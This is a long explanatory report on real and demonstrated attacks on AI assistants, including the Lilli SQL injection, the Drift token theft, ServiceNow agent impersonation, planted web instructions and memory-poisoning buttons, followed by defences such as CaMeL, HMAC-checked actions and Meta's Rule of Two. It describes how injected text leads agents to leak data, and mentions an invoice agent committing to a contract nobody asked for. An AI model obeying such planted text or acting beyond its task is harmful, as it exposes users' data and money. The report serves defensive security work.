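In 2023 McKinsey gave its staff an assistant called Lilli, which is separate from the customer-service agent that Zenity imitated. Consultants use Lilli to search more than 100,000 documents and to discuss strategy, mergers and client work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March 2026, describes how an AI agent broke into Lilli.

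CodeWall is a startup that sells automated security testing. Its founder, Paul Price, is also its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. He asked a model to suggest prominent organisations with public rules for reporting security flaws, and it picked McKinsey. On 28 February his AI agent began the attack with no password or inside knowledge. The Stack reports that the break-in took two hours and cost $20 in tokens.

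The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli's software accepted requests from other programs. Of these, 22 did not require a login. One of those 22 had a flaw called SQL injection, which lets an outsider's input run as a database command. McKinsey's developers had used parameterised queries, the usual protection, but had left one part of the request unprotected. CodeWall says the flaw let the agent read and change the entire live database. It reported access to the following material, some of it through other weaknesses.

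| Material | Reported number |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as plain text | 46.5 million |
| Chunks of documents for the assistant to search | 3.68 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| AI assistants | 384,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| System prompts and model settings | 95 |

This route can be much faster than asking questions. If a search returned five chunks per question, an attacker would need at least 736,000 questions to collect 3.68 million chunks through the chat. The agent also combined the database flaw with a missing permission check to read individual employees' search histories.

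### How much the agent actually took

CodeWall told McKinsey about the flaws on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that the firm fixed the problem within hours of confirming it, and that an investigation supported by an outside forensics company found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information.

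The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, distinguishes between what an intruder could have reached, what the intruder opened, and what the intruder took. CodeWall's figures mostly describe what the agent could have reached, and they may be row counts that it got from the database without reading the rows. McKinsey's statement covers only whether somebody opened client data. It doesn't contradict CodeWall's claim that the database returned live data, including an employee's identifier. The agent probably read few of the messages, because reading a large share of them would almost certainly have exposed client information.

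CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its figures. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended his post before it appeared. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, but that does not mean it confirmed them.

The 728,000 files are the most doubtful item. CodeWall says it found the file names, which were sensitive in themselves, and addresses for downloading the files. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". McKinsey didn't make that claim in its public statement. CodeWall doesn't report opening any of the files, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the addresses would have worked. A competitor could learn from the names alone which companies McKinsey was advising and on what.

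Commentators also disagree about whether CodeWall had permission. Price regards McKinsey's public disclosure policy as explicit authorisation, but Kiledjian points out that nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live database.

### What writable system prompts would allow

McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the database that CodeWall's agent could change. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them, but doesn't say its agent did. Press coverage often mentions "95 writable system prompts", a phrase from a security director quoted in The Stack. CodeWall's count of 95 covers model settings as well as prompts, so there may be fewer than 95 prompts.

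Rewriting a system prompt gives an attacker a large advantage over typing an injection into the chat. The rewritten prompt affects everyone who uses the assistant, and the model is trained to prioritise it, while an injection usually affects one conversation and the model may resist it. D'Angelo explains in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that a write to the database changes the model's behaviour without any new program code for engineers to review.

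CodeWall suggests that an attacker could use this power to make Lilli give subtly wrong financial advice, which consultants would trust because it came from their own firm's tool. It also suggests that the attacker could remove Lilli's instructions on what to refuse, or have it slip confidential details into answers in the hope that a consultant would paste them into a document for a client.

At Marlow, an intruder who deleted the $100 refund limit from the support assistant's prompt would gain nothing if the refund tool also enforced the limit. But the intruder could add a line telling customers to call a fake helpline about their payments, and the refund tool's checks would not stop that message from reaching every customer who opened the chat.

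CodeWall claims that such a change "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, since a company that logs database changes or keeps earlier versions of its prompts could notice it. Marlow could store its prompts with its program code, where a second engineer has to approve each change, and give the live assistant read-only access to them.

### Tokens stolen from the Drift chatbot

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, held access tokens that let Drift use those companies' other systems, including their Salesforce CRMs. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin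 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used them from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of CRM data, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The intruder also used tokens for Drift's email connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (2025) attributes the often-quoted figure of 1.5 billion to the extortion group that claimed the attack, and that group has an interest in a large number. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why the company kept the tokens where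 it did.

A Drift customer could have configured its own chatbot correctly and still lost its data. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of internet addresses. This thief connected from elsewhere, so a customer whose CRM accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would probably have kept the thief out.

### The McHire recruitment chatbot

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, a recruitment site where applicants give their details to a chatbot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. The security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the chatbot was limited to prepared responses. They then guessed the password to a Paradox test account, 123456, and found that the software would show them any applicant's record without checking whether that account had a right to it (*Would you like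 an IDOR with that?*, 2025). This flaw is usually called an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, and CodeWall reported one in Lilli too.

Carroll and Curry say they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants, but the number of people at risk was probably lower. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox says most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information. It also says the researchers downloaded only seven records, five of them with names and contact details. Nobody had used the test account since 2019, and the company's penetration tests had missed the fault.

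Paradox said the problem affected only one client. But Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware had separately stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer that June, including some for the accounts of Pepsi, Lockheed Martin and other large customers. Paradox replied that few of the passwords still worked and that it had required a stronger login since 2020.

### ServiceNow's virtual agent

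Large companies use ServiceNow to handle staff requests, such as fixing computer problems and setting up new accounts. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from outside programs such as Slack. AppOmni, a security firm, found two flaws in how the software identified the sender. ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret code for certain connections, so anyone who learned it could use it against any of them. Once a sender supplied the code, the software needed only an employee's email address to treat the sender as that employee. An outsider could therefore pose as an administrator without a password or a second authentication factor.

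AppOmni considered these faults fairly minor on their own, partly because the attacker couldn't see the replies. They became serious because ServiceNow also supplied a ready-made AI agent that could create almost any kind of record. In AppOmni's demonstration, the agent created a new account and gave it administrator rights. The agent asked for approval before each change, but it accepted the attacker's approval because the software had already identified the attacker as the administrator. The attacker didn't need to trick the agent with deceptive instructions, since administrators are allowed to create accounts.

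AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow changed the shared code and removed the agent. The company disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026 with a severity score of 9.3, according to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix.

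### Stored conversations as a target

An assistant's stored conversations can be more valuable to an attacker than the data it can currently access. A prompt injection can usually reach what is in the current context and what the tools can fetch, while a log may hold everything that every user has typed for years, including information the company never asked for.

Cloudflare (2025) gives the clearest example. The internet infrastructure company used Drift on its website, and on 17 August the thief copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support messages, but some had done so while trying to fix a problem. Its staff searched the stolen text and found 104 working or expired keys to Cloudflare's services. They replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse. The text could also have contained other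 companies' keys, so Cloudflare told customers to treat anything they had ever sent to support as compromised.

Some companies leave such logs open to anybody. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes three databases from Sears Home Services, a US appliance repair business, that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found online with no password protection. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's chatbots and voice agents, along with names, addresses and repair details. Some recordings continued after the call and picked up sounds from the customer's home.

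Companies keep conversations to train their systems and check quality, but they rarely need all of them indefinitely. If Marlow deleted its chat logs after 90 days, an intruder would get three months of customers' messages instead of perhaps five years' worth.

### Which ordinary controls were missing

| Case | Within the intruder's reach | Copied, as far as anyone has reported | Missing control | Who did it |
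|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilli | Staff messages, document chunks, system prompts | Some live data, amount unknown | Logins on 22 endpoints, and safe database queries | Researcher |
| Drift | CRM records of hundreds of companies, and a few mailboxes | Large exports, including support cases | Protection for Salesloft's code account and the stored tokens | Criminals |
| McHire | Up to 64 million chat records | Seven records | A strong password, and a permission check on each record | Researchers |
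| ServiceNow | Whatever the impersonated employee could open or change | No customer data | A separate secret for each customer, and proof of identity | Researcher |

Engineers knew how to build all of these controls long before companies had AI assistants. A better-trained model would not have helped in any of the four cases, and an injection filter would have had nothing suspicious to detect. The ServiceNow flaw most resembles the Instagram one, where software also failed to verify that an email address belonged to the person using it.

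Researchers had reasons to stop early, so the small amounts they copied are weak evidence of what a criminal would have taken. The Drift thief had similar access and exported whatever looked useful.

McKinsey, Paradox and ServiceNow all say they found no sign that criminals had got in first. The value of that assurance depends on how well each company recorded who had opened what. McKinsey's Lilli had been running for more than two years when CodeWall's agent reached it. At Cloudflare, the thief deleted the export job after finishing it, and investigators could reconstruct the theft only because other logs had survived.

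## Which attacks have happened outside tests

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, often on systems they had built themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) grades evidence about attacks on AI agents by how close it comes to real harm. The grades run from hypotheses through controlled tests and observations of real systems to confirmed incidents. Matsuoka warns that an attack remains a scenario until someone observes all its steps together, even if separate experiments have demonstrated each step.

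The table sorts the main cases in a similar way. Its last column includes competitors as well as criminals.

| Goal | Laboratory tests | Researchers' demonstrations on live products | Use by criminals or competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 296 of 363 models revealed a secret | 1,064 of 1,200 applications leaked | Queries to OpenEvidence that a competitor's side admitted causing |
| Other customers' records | A replica of McKinsey's customer-service agent emailed out CRM records | Email support agents, McHire, ForcedLeak | Drift, through stolen tokens |
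| Copy of a document store | Up to 97% of a 1,000-passage store | Custom GPTs in 2024 | None confirmed |
| Particular internal documents | A simulated report, reconstructed over 20 turns | EchoLeak, SearchLeak | None confirmed |
| Refunds, account changes, messages | Airline and shop agents talked out of their rules | False messages at Bunq and in Slack | Instagram account takeovers |

Researchers have achieved all of the attackers' goals in the laboratory and on live products. Fewer crimes have been confirmed, and they relied much less on manipulating a model. Meta blames the Instagram takeovers on a missing email check, and the Drift thief did not need the chatbot to answer any questions.

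The two "none confirmed" entries are weak evidence that nobody has tried. Someone who copies a document store by asking ordinary questions looks much like a busy customer, and the company may not notice the theft because it still has the original documents.

### What "no known exploitation" can establish

Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had used EchoLeak, the flaw that let a planted email extract data through Copilot. Microsoft could check this better than anyone else because it ran both Copilot and the Teams service through which the data left. Its statement probably rules out a large campaign using the researchers' exact method.

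The statement can't rule out an attack that used one carefully worded email to one executive. EchoLeak's email resembled office correspondence, and the browser sent its request to a Microsoft service on the approved list, so neither would stand out in a log. Outsiders don't know what share of such attacks Microsoft's search would have caught. If it would have caught 80%, finding none would reduce the odds of an attack having happened to one-fifth of their earlier value. If it would have caught only 10%, the odds would barely change.

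The OECD's international database of AI incidents probably misclassifies SearchLeak, the later Copilot flaw that required a click. Its entry, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, lists the flaw as having caused actual harm, on the grounds that Microsoft patched it "after being exploited". The entry names no victim, and the OECD labels this reasoning as AI-generated. The text probably refers to a demonstration by Varonis, the firm that found the flaw, rather than a real attack.

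### Planted instructions on the web and in email

Three companies have looked for planted instructions in places where assistants might read them.

| | Google | Microsoft | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion web pages each | AI-related links in email over 60 days | Web pages in the company's own security data |
| Count | Not published | 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies | No total; 12 cases described in detail |
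| Apparent purpose | Mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion and keeping AI agents away | Promotion | Irrelevant output 28.6%, data destruction 14.2%, getting past AI moderation 9.5% |
| Judged malicious | No share given; up 32% in three months | None by criminals; all came from real businesses | No share given; 8 of the 12 cases rated high or critical |

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its researchers first looked for phrases common in prompt injections, then used Gemini to classify the intent of each passage, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection.

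Some of the real attempts came from website owners who wanted AI assistants to change their tone or recommend the owner's business. One owner tried to trap visiting agents on a page that never finished loading. Few attempts aimed to steal data, and those used simpler methods than researchers had already published. Some pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete the user's files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

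The number of pages in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The count is unknown, so this could be a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another company, Forcepoint, published evidence of real attacks in the same week.

Google's method may also make attackers look less skilled than they are. It searches for familiar phrases, so it would probably miss an attack like the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned an AI. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A criminal who wanted Marlow's contracts would have little reason to put instructions on a public page when they could email them to a buyer.

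*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 paper from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming picture. Unit 42 rates an instruction by the harm it would do if it succeeded, so a hidden comment telling an AI to delete a database counts as critical. Google found similar commands and attributed most of them to individual website owners playing pranks or running experiments. The two assessments are compatible because Unit 42 rated the possible damage, while Google rated the chance of success.

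Some of Unit 42's cases look like serious attempts at fraud. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement, though Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled an ad checker in actual use. Other pages contained text meant to make an agent buy running shoes or send $5,000 to someone's payment account. One contained a request for a company's contact data, which is close to what someone attacking an enterprise assistant would want.

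Microsoft (2026) found that some companies use "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites and in emails to promote themselves through readers' own assistants. Clicking the button opens the assistant with a prewritten request to summarize the article and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations. A Marlow buyer might click such a button on a supplier's blog and, weeks later, get a recommendation for that supplier without knowing why.

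Microsoft's 50 examples were all attempts to change an assistant's memory for promotion. This goal isn't in the table above, because the attacker takes no data and breaks no refund rule. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in Copilot. Because the examples were all promotional, they can't be used to estimate how often criminals send links that make an assistant look for passwords.

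### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves began taking about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, a large exchange. Binance published an initial report five days later. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the operation, which had lasted five months and used one of the company's own AI tools.

The attack on Binance began in June, when an engineer on its wallet team installed tampered software. He had clicked a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026). Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his job and his colleagues.

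In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for work, and interviewed him for a job at a company that didn't exist. They then gave him a coding test containing malware, which replaced a real development tool on his computer with a version that could communicate with the attackers and run commands.

On 20 October, the attackers used the internal AI tool and the second engineer's computer to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

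The tool helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to the systems of two others. In the published sequence of events, it didn't choose the target or send the money. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) cautions that Binance's report doesn't establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

It is harder to tell whether the theft would have failed without the tool. The attackers could already run commands on the engineer's computer and might have found another way to reach his colleagues. But the AI tool may have had access that he lacked, which would make it a confused deputy and a necessary part of the attack. The sequence that Constantin and Landymore describe doesn't settle this or show that the attackers used prompt injection. They may not have needed it if the tool accepted requests from the engineer's computer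 as his own.

Landymore's headline attributes the theft to employees' "vibe coding", meaning having an AI write their software. That describes the June infection, which Binance caught, better than the later steps that led to the money. Binance, as the victim, has a reason to emphasise how elaborate the attack was, and the investigation is still under way. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that the company has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials.

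### What the attackers wanted

Money is the best-supported motive. The Instagram attackers pointed to the resale value of short usernames, and an extortion group claimed responsibility for the Drift theft. The FBI attributes the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, though North Korea denies it.

A state may therefore have been behind the largest of these thefts, but the attackers took cryptocurrency and there is no sign that they wanted secrets. Espionage is still a plausible motive, though there is little public evidence of it. McKinsey's file names would have interested a spy or a rival consultant, but the known intruder was a security startup's AI agent.

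Businesses want different things from assistants. OpenEvidence's competitors allegedly wanted its system prompt or a copy of its product, though no court ruled on the allegation. The companies behind Microsoft's 50 examples wanted assistants to recommend them.

The Instagram attackers who defaced well-known accounts wanted attention, which made the attack easy to discover. Extortionists also have to reveal themselves to get paid. A competitor copying a document store would try to avoid notice, so the known cases probably overrepresent attackers who wanted an audience or took something the victim would miss.

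Researchers have motives too, such as the bounties companies paid for the flaws in Copilot Studio and email support agents. CodeWall also chose its target from organisations with public rules for reporting flaws. Companies that invite such reports will appear in the record more often, even if their systems are no weaker than anyone else's.

### Biases in the public record

Many of the demonstrations come from firms that sell protection against the attacks they demonstrate. *Fooling AI Agents*, for instance, recommends several Palo Alto Networks products. The affected companies' repairs confirm that the flaws are usually real. But a firm can publish the one attempt that worked and leave out the failures, and the accounts of EchoLeak and the Bunq attack give no success rates.

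Many of the predictions also come from security firms. In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*, Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security firm Bugcrowd, expects AI agents to become the "No. 1 attack vector". Axios points out that many of the AI labs' recent incidents involved agents acting in unintended ways, rather than someone hacking them to break into an organisation.

Some reports exaggerate researchers' findings. AI News (2026) reported that Google's researchers had warned that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, although Google had found mostly pranks and experiments. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) misreported 50 prompts from 31 companies as "over 50 companies". Counting incidents from such summaries would give too high a total.

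Companies don't disclose every attack, so the public record is incomplete. Much of what we know about the Instagram takeovers comes from notices Meta sent to state attorneys general, because US states require companies to report many breaches of personal data. Those laws generally don't cover a stolen system prompt, supplier contract or pricing plan. If Marlow lost its board papers through an assistant, it might never have to tell the public. It would have even less reason to announce an attack that failed, so nobody can calculate a success rate for real attackers.

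Severity scores don't fill this gap. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5, while the database gave it 7.5.

Small differences in judgement can produce these gaps. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, an easy attack over the internet that needs no account and exposes confidential data scores 7.5 if it works without any action by the victim, and 6.5 if the victim has to click. That difference alone could account for the two SearchLeak scores. If the assessor also decides that the flaw in one component exposes data protected by another, the score rises from 7.5 to 8.6. If they decide that the attacker can also alter some data, it rises to 9.3.

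These scores measure how severe a software flaw could be, whether or not anyone has exploited it. EchoLeak scored 9.3, though it has no known victims. The fake job interview that led to Binance's losses has no score because it wasn't a software flaw.

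## Limiting what a successful attack can reach

David C expects prompt injection to remain a risk that no product can remove, so he advises companies to plan for attacks that succeed. OWASP's advice not to use a system prompt as a security control rests on a similar assumption. David C writes that, in the worst case, an injection amounts to giving the attacker direct access to the assistant's tools. At Marlow, a stranger could then look up orders, change addresses, issue refunds and send confirmation emails. He suggests that a language model may be wrong for the job if a company can't accept the damage an attacker could still do after it has limited those tools.

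Marlow can apply limits when the software looks up a record, when it carries out an action, when private data is combined with outside text, and when an employee approves a request.

### Looking up records with the customer's own permissions

Marlow's order lookup should take the account number from the customer's login, and the model should have no way to supply or change it. If a customer persuades the model to request her neighbour's order, the software searches for that order under her own account number and finds no match.

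*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) covers almost the same case, a furniture retailer's support chatbot. It suggests either restricting the chatbot to one customer's data for the whole session or asking for the customer's credentials when the chatbot tries to act, for example by starting a return.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds to Microsoft's advice on short-lived privileges by recommending that credentials cover only the current task and that the system holding the data check each request. Marlow's CRM could accept a token that lets the assistant read one customer's orders for a few minutes. Someone who stole that token would get far less than the Drift thief did.

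The lookup should also return only the details the task needs, because models often request more than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 ordinary tasks with no attacker present. The models fetched personal data that the task didn't require in 7% to 52% of cases, and the models that completed more tasks generally fetched more of it. Prompt instructions prevented only a small part of this. Marlow's delivery lookup could return just a date and a status.

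These permissions don't stop an impostor who has signed in as the customer, or a planted email that exploits an employee's access. David C passes on a stricter rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's enquiry could then do only what the stranger could do. This rule would have stopped ForcedLeak, but it would also stop a buyer's assistant from comparing a supplier's email with Marlow's sales figures.

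### Checking an action before the tool runs

A refund tool that enforces the $100 limit is useful only if it carries out the same request that passed the check. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a way to guarantee this.

Suppose the model proposes an $80 refund for a lamp. Software outside the model's control adds the customer's identity and session, then writes out the whole request in a fixed form. A policy program checks the request and ties its approval to a short code:

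h = HMAC(k, request)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a code, h, from a message and a secret key, k. Changing any detail of the request changes h. Only one component can make the payment, and it first recomputes the code. It refuses to pay if the codes differ, or if the approval is too old or has already been used. An attacker who controls the model therefore can't get approval for $80 and then change the amount or the recipient.

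Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some of the text they read contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% without a defence to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. These results also reflect SecureClaw's separate protection for private data.

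A request can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. A customer who lies about a broken lamp can get her $80. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that renews a software subscription so it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract. A check therefore has to cover whether the action is part of the assigned task, as well as whether it is within the spending limit.

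Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a stricter design, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Marlow's model could choose "show my last order", for example, and the website, not the model, would display the order. Text planted in the order record couldn't influence the model, but a customer with an unusual request would get no help.

A milder version lets the model word the answer but first removes the customer's message from the context. If a customer asks for the price of a sofa and tries to talk the model into a discount, the software turns her message into a price query. The model then writes the reply from the query and its result, without seeing her argument.

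### Separating the plan from the data

The employee assistant needs a different kind of protection, because its user is honest and the attacker's text arrives by email. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models, a privileged one that plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined one that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this idea into a complete system.

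Suppose a Marlow buyer asks the assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to the warehouse manager. CaMeL would handle the request as follows.

1. The privileged model sees only the buyer's request and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the date, and send it to the manager.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a date. The software stores the date in a variable, and the privileged model never sees its value.
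4. Before sending the message, the software checks where the value came from and whether the manager may receive it.

If the email contains an instruction to send Marlow's contracts to an outsider, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending anything and can't add a step to the program.

The quarantined model can still return a false date or leak data that it received for a legitimate reason. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that uses private notes to answer an email. An injection makes the quarantined model copy the notes into its answer, which the program then sends as planned. Splitting the models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also labels each value with its source and who may read it, and the label on the notes would block the reply.

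### What the separation costs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints CaMeL's published results. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed 62.5% to 81.4% of the tasks in each of AgentDojo's four areas, and only one of 963 attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it stopped every attack but completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

Later studies clarify the drawbacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reruns CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a related system that writes a complete plan and checks all its labels before running any of it.

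| Study | Comparison | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL without, then with, its policy checks | 67–71%, then 37.5% | 5 of 622, then 0 of 588 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | No CaMeL, then CaMeL on each agent without policy checks | 21.6 percentage points fewer | 12.9%, then 0.2% |
| Girrens and Wang | SPA without, then with, label checks | 53%, then 29% | 0.4%, then 0.0% |
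| Ma and Schmid | No defence, then SecureClaw | 70%, then 61% | 31.5%, then 0.6% |

In the studies by Garby and colleagues and by Girrens and Wang, fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all the attacks. Adding label checks stopped the last few but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The label checks stopped so few attacks partly because of the benchmark, in which 97 of the 144 banking attacks needed a tool that the plan would never have included. An attacker who knew about the design would instead tamper with the values in the planned steps, which the label checks are meant to catch.

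The benchmark has also become too easy for the newest models. Without CaMeL, attacks on the groups of agents succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in large-scale tests. The restrictions also reduced ordinary performance less in stronger models. The two strongest lost 13.4 points on average, compared with 21.6 for all five.

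Many of the tasks are lost because the system makes its plan before it reads the data. If the supplier's email says that the new date is in an attachment, the system can't find the date unless its plan includes a step for opening attachments. AgentDojo may understate this problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks that require the agent to adjust its plan as it works, and GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with each defence built on it than with no defence.

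Other tasks fail because they depend on information from outsiders. When a buyer asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, the account number comes from the supplier's email, so a strict label check blocks the payment. Without the check, a criminal who sends a fake invoice could receive the money. In SPA, about 53% of runs stopped at the label checks, usually for similar reasons.

Garby and colleagues let the planning model declare, before it sees any outside text, that a particular outside value may be used. Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in that situation, but Marlow could do so with ordinary code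 that compares the account number with the one the supplier had registered.

### Where the separation can break down

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how CaMeL can be defeated when a company connects several agents, each with its own planning model. One agent read a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent summarised the result and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as a request from its user, so it also emailed the data to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, which stopped every attack in their test but lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average.

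The labels can also miss a leak. A program might set a variable to "no" only when a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step and the variable keeps its earlier value and its public label, so anyone who can see the variable learns something about the balance. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's software missed such leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* notes that CaMeL has a strict mode designed to catch them. The paper also shows that a refused request can leak private data if the attacker can see what the request contained, so an error message should name only the tool the software refused to run.

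Assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planner has to anticipate what might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with many branches, such as one for when a cookie notice appears. The design kept up to 57% of the leading models' performance. A malicious advertisement could still imitate a cookie notice and get the agent to click it, because the plan included clicking on cookie notices.

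SecureClaw avoids some of these problems by keeping most private data away from the model. When the assistant opens an invoice, it receives a reference number and a short summary. Trusted software inserts the real document only when carrying out an approved action. In tests on AgentLeak, which also counts leaks in messages between agents and in shared memory, the share of cases with a leak fell from 94% to 3%. The summary is the weak point because the model can repeat anything in it.

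Most of these designs also assume that the user is honest, so they suit Marlow's employee assistant much better than its public one, where the person writing the request may be the attacker.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline that doesn't require a special system. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these abilities in one session:

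- reading untrusted text
- accessing private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside.

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers harmful actions such as refunds. Marlow's employee assistant has all three abilities. Marlow could let the assistant read outside email and internal documents but send messages only to approved recipients. It could instead let the assistant answer questions about internal documents and send email, but keep it from seeing messages sent by strangers. An agent can also change modes during a session, for instance by searching the web, then losing its outside connection before it opens internal files.

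The rule, read strictly, also applies to the support assistant, which reads strangers' messages, looks up customer records and issues refunds. Restricting each session to the customer's own account would remove most of the danger, since a customer who attacked the assistant could obtain only her own data. Marlow would still need checks on refunds.

Meta says the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer. The false message in the Bunq demonstration is one example. Meta says a person should approve the actions of an agent that needs all three abilities, but it acknowledges that people may click through a warning without reading it.

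### When human approval fails

Approval works only if the reviewer sees what the software is about to do. Suppose a stranger emails a Marlow buyer about a late delivery and hides instructions in text that doesn't show on the screen. The assistant reads the instructions, looks up a contract price and drafts a reply with the price encoded in invisible characters. The buyer sees a normal email and a polite answer, so she approves the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user could miss an attack like this.

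They also point out that someone without technical knowledge can't judge a computer command, and that a long email is much harder to check when a voice assistant reads it aloud. Skipping approval for messages to colleagues isn't safe either, since an attacker might want the assistant to tell a colleague to ignore a security alert.

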